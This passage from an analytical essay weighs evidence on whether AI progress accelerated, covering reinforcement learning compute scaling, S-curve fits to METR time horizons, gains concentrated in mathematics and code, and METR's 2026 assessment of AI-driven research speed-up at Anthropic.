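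If reinforcement learning starts with 1% as much computation as pretraining and grows tenfold every six months, while pretraining grows 3.5-fold a year, the two would be equal after about 16 months. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation raises scores by the same amount, scores rise by twice that amount a year at first, but by only about half of it when reinforcement learning's growth drops to 3.5-fold a year.

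Estimates for real models suggest that this limit was already near in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that o3's reinforcement learning used about 10% as much computation as its pretraining. A launch slide for xAI's Grok 4, released three months later, implied a figure of 100%, although Epoch AI thinks the true figure is between 10% and 100%. Grok 4 scored about the same as o3 on the ECI, 146.9 against 147.1. The models come from different companies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra reinforcement learning, but it gives no sign of a large gain.

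A speed-up would have a permanent effect even if growth later returned to its old rate. After two years with a doubling time of three and a half months instead of seven, the time horizon would be about 11 times as long as on the slower path (2^(24/7)).

Growth in the ECI had not slowed by September 2026, which counts against the early versions of this forecast but doesn't refute those that expected a gradual slowdown through 2026 and 2027. Something else, such as the use of AI in research, may also have kept progress going as the gains from reinforcement learning shrank. In that case, the argument about reinforcement learning could be right even if the forecast of slower progress is wrong.

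### A curve that flattens

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau fits METR's time horizons about as well as continued exponential growth does. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so a good exponential fit to past data can't rule out a later plateau. They use METR's original results for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

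They began with one S-curve for the time horizon in minutes. Its inflection point, where growth in minutes per month starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, before they wrote the paper. METR's researchers had reported that an S-curve would put this point far in the future.

Their main model treats the time horizon h as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here b(t) is the quality of the base model and r(t) is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning training. Both follow S-curves over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their sizes. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one reaches its inflection point, then levels off. Growth continues as long as each new technology takes over when gains from the previous one run out, and it stops if no further breakthrough follows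 reasoning.

The fitted curve for base models had its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. Ge and colleagues compared how well several curves fit the existing data, and the square roots of their mean squared errors give a typical error in minutes:

| Curve | Typical error |
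|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 5 minutes |
| Product of two S-curves | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Product of two flexible polynomial curves | 23 minutes |
| Product with exponentials in place of the S-curves | 54 minutes |

This ranking is weak evidence for a plateau. The errors were measured on the same data used to fit the curves, whereas Epoch AI's test used later data. Errors in minutes also depend almost entirely on the newest models. A 10% miss adds about 188 to the sum of squared errors for GPT-5 (137 minutes), but only 0.3 for GPT-4 (5.4 minutes). The single S-curve was fitted to minimise this sum, whereas METR's line was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to offer a rigorous alternative.

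The single S-curve was already too low when the paper appeared. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The record at that point, in June 2025, was roughly 100 minutes, so the ceiling would be about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had a time horizon of 289 minutes in the same version of METR's measure. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. This was also far above the two-part model's prediction, because that model still followed METR's older trend at the time.

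The two-part model's main prediction is about the period after June 2026, when METR's original tasks had become too short to test it. The ECI can be used to check it indirectly. After the inflection point, the reasoning part of the formula can increase the time horizon by less than a factor of two, and one doubling corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points under Ho and colleagues' formula. Claude Fable 5, released three days after the predicted inflection point, scored 162.5. Astra scored 4.5 points more in September, which would be nearly all the remaining growth in three months. The conversion is rough, and the base model could contribute a little more. But unless growth stopped almost immediately after Astra, the fitted model's ceiling was wrong.

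The broader claim that exponential progress needs new breakthroughs is harder to test, because the model can always fit further growth by adding a third S-curve for the next technology. It also offers no way to predict when such technologies will arrive, so it is less useful for forecasting than for explaining past progress.

### Gains in mathematics and code

The speed-up may also be real but narrow. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and Epoch AI notes that the three metrics that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately worked on both. DeepSeek's reasoning training fits this pattern, since it helped far more with competition mathematics than with MMLU's broad range of subjects. If so, a chart of the ECI overstates how much progress sped up in writing, management or legal advice.

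The WeirdML result does not fully fit this explanation. WeirdML also consists of programming tasks with automatic scoring, so if checkable answers were enough to produce a speed-up, it should have shown one. Perhaps the gains depend on conditions that developers use in training but WeirdML doesn't allow, such as many attempts and access to tools. In that case, the acceleration would be even narrower.

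Evidence from tasks without checkable answers mostly shows how well models perform, not how fast they are improving. METR's evaluations of November 2026 found models weak on tasks that needed judgment, but models can be weak at such tasks and still be improving quickly. METR also found similar rates of progress on its messier and cleaner tasks, but programs scored all of those tasks. To measure a speed-up in judgment, researchers would have to give the same judgment tasks to models released from 2023 onwards and have people grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

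### Acceleration at Anthropic from late 2025

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines a later change of pace at Anthropic. METR studied the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data on training, computation and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also interviewed about 15 employees.

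The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025 the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The comparison period begins at about the time of Epoch AI's break, so METR was describing a further speed-up from the faster pace of 2024. METR's and Epoch AI's factors can't simply be multiplied, because the indexes differ and Epoch AI's covers all developers.

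METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Its best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. According to Infobae, METR gave these ratings little weight because they were quick answers to informal polls and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

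The estimated size of the acceleration depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. METR included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Its figure is higher than the 1.7-times speed-up in Anthropic's documentation for the Haiku 5.5 model because METR used this newer data. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump in 2026 and otherwise no change of pace.

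METR also lists reasons why its estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The estimate could also underestimate future progress if AI takes over more of the research. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating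 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a partial check. The score of Anthropic's best released model rose by 12.9 ECI points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22.4 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, the same ratio as in the Haiku documentation. Anthropic had released nothing that scored higher by 1 September 2026, and extending the second period to that date lowers the ratio to 1.3. Some of the gain came from catching up with other companies. Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5 when it came out, while Fable 5 held the overall record. From GPT-5 to Fable 5, the record across all companies rose by 14.9 points a year, almost exactly its pace since o1-mini.
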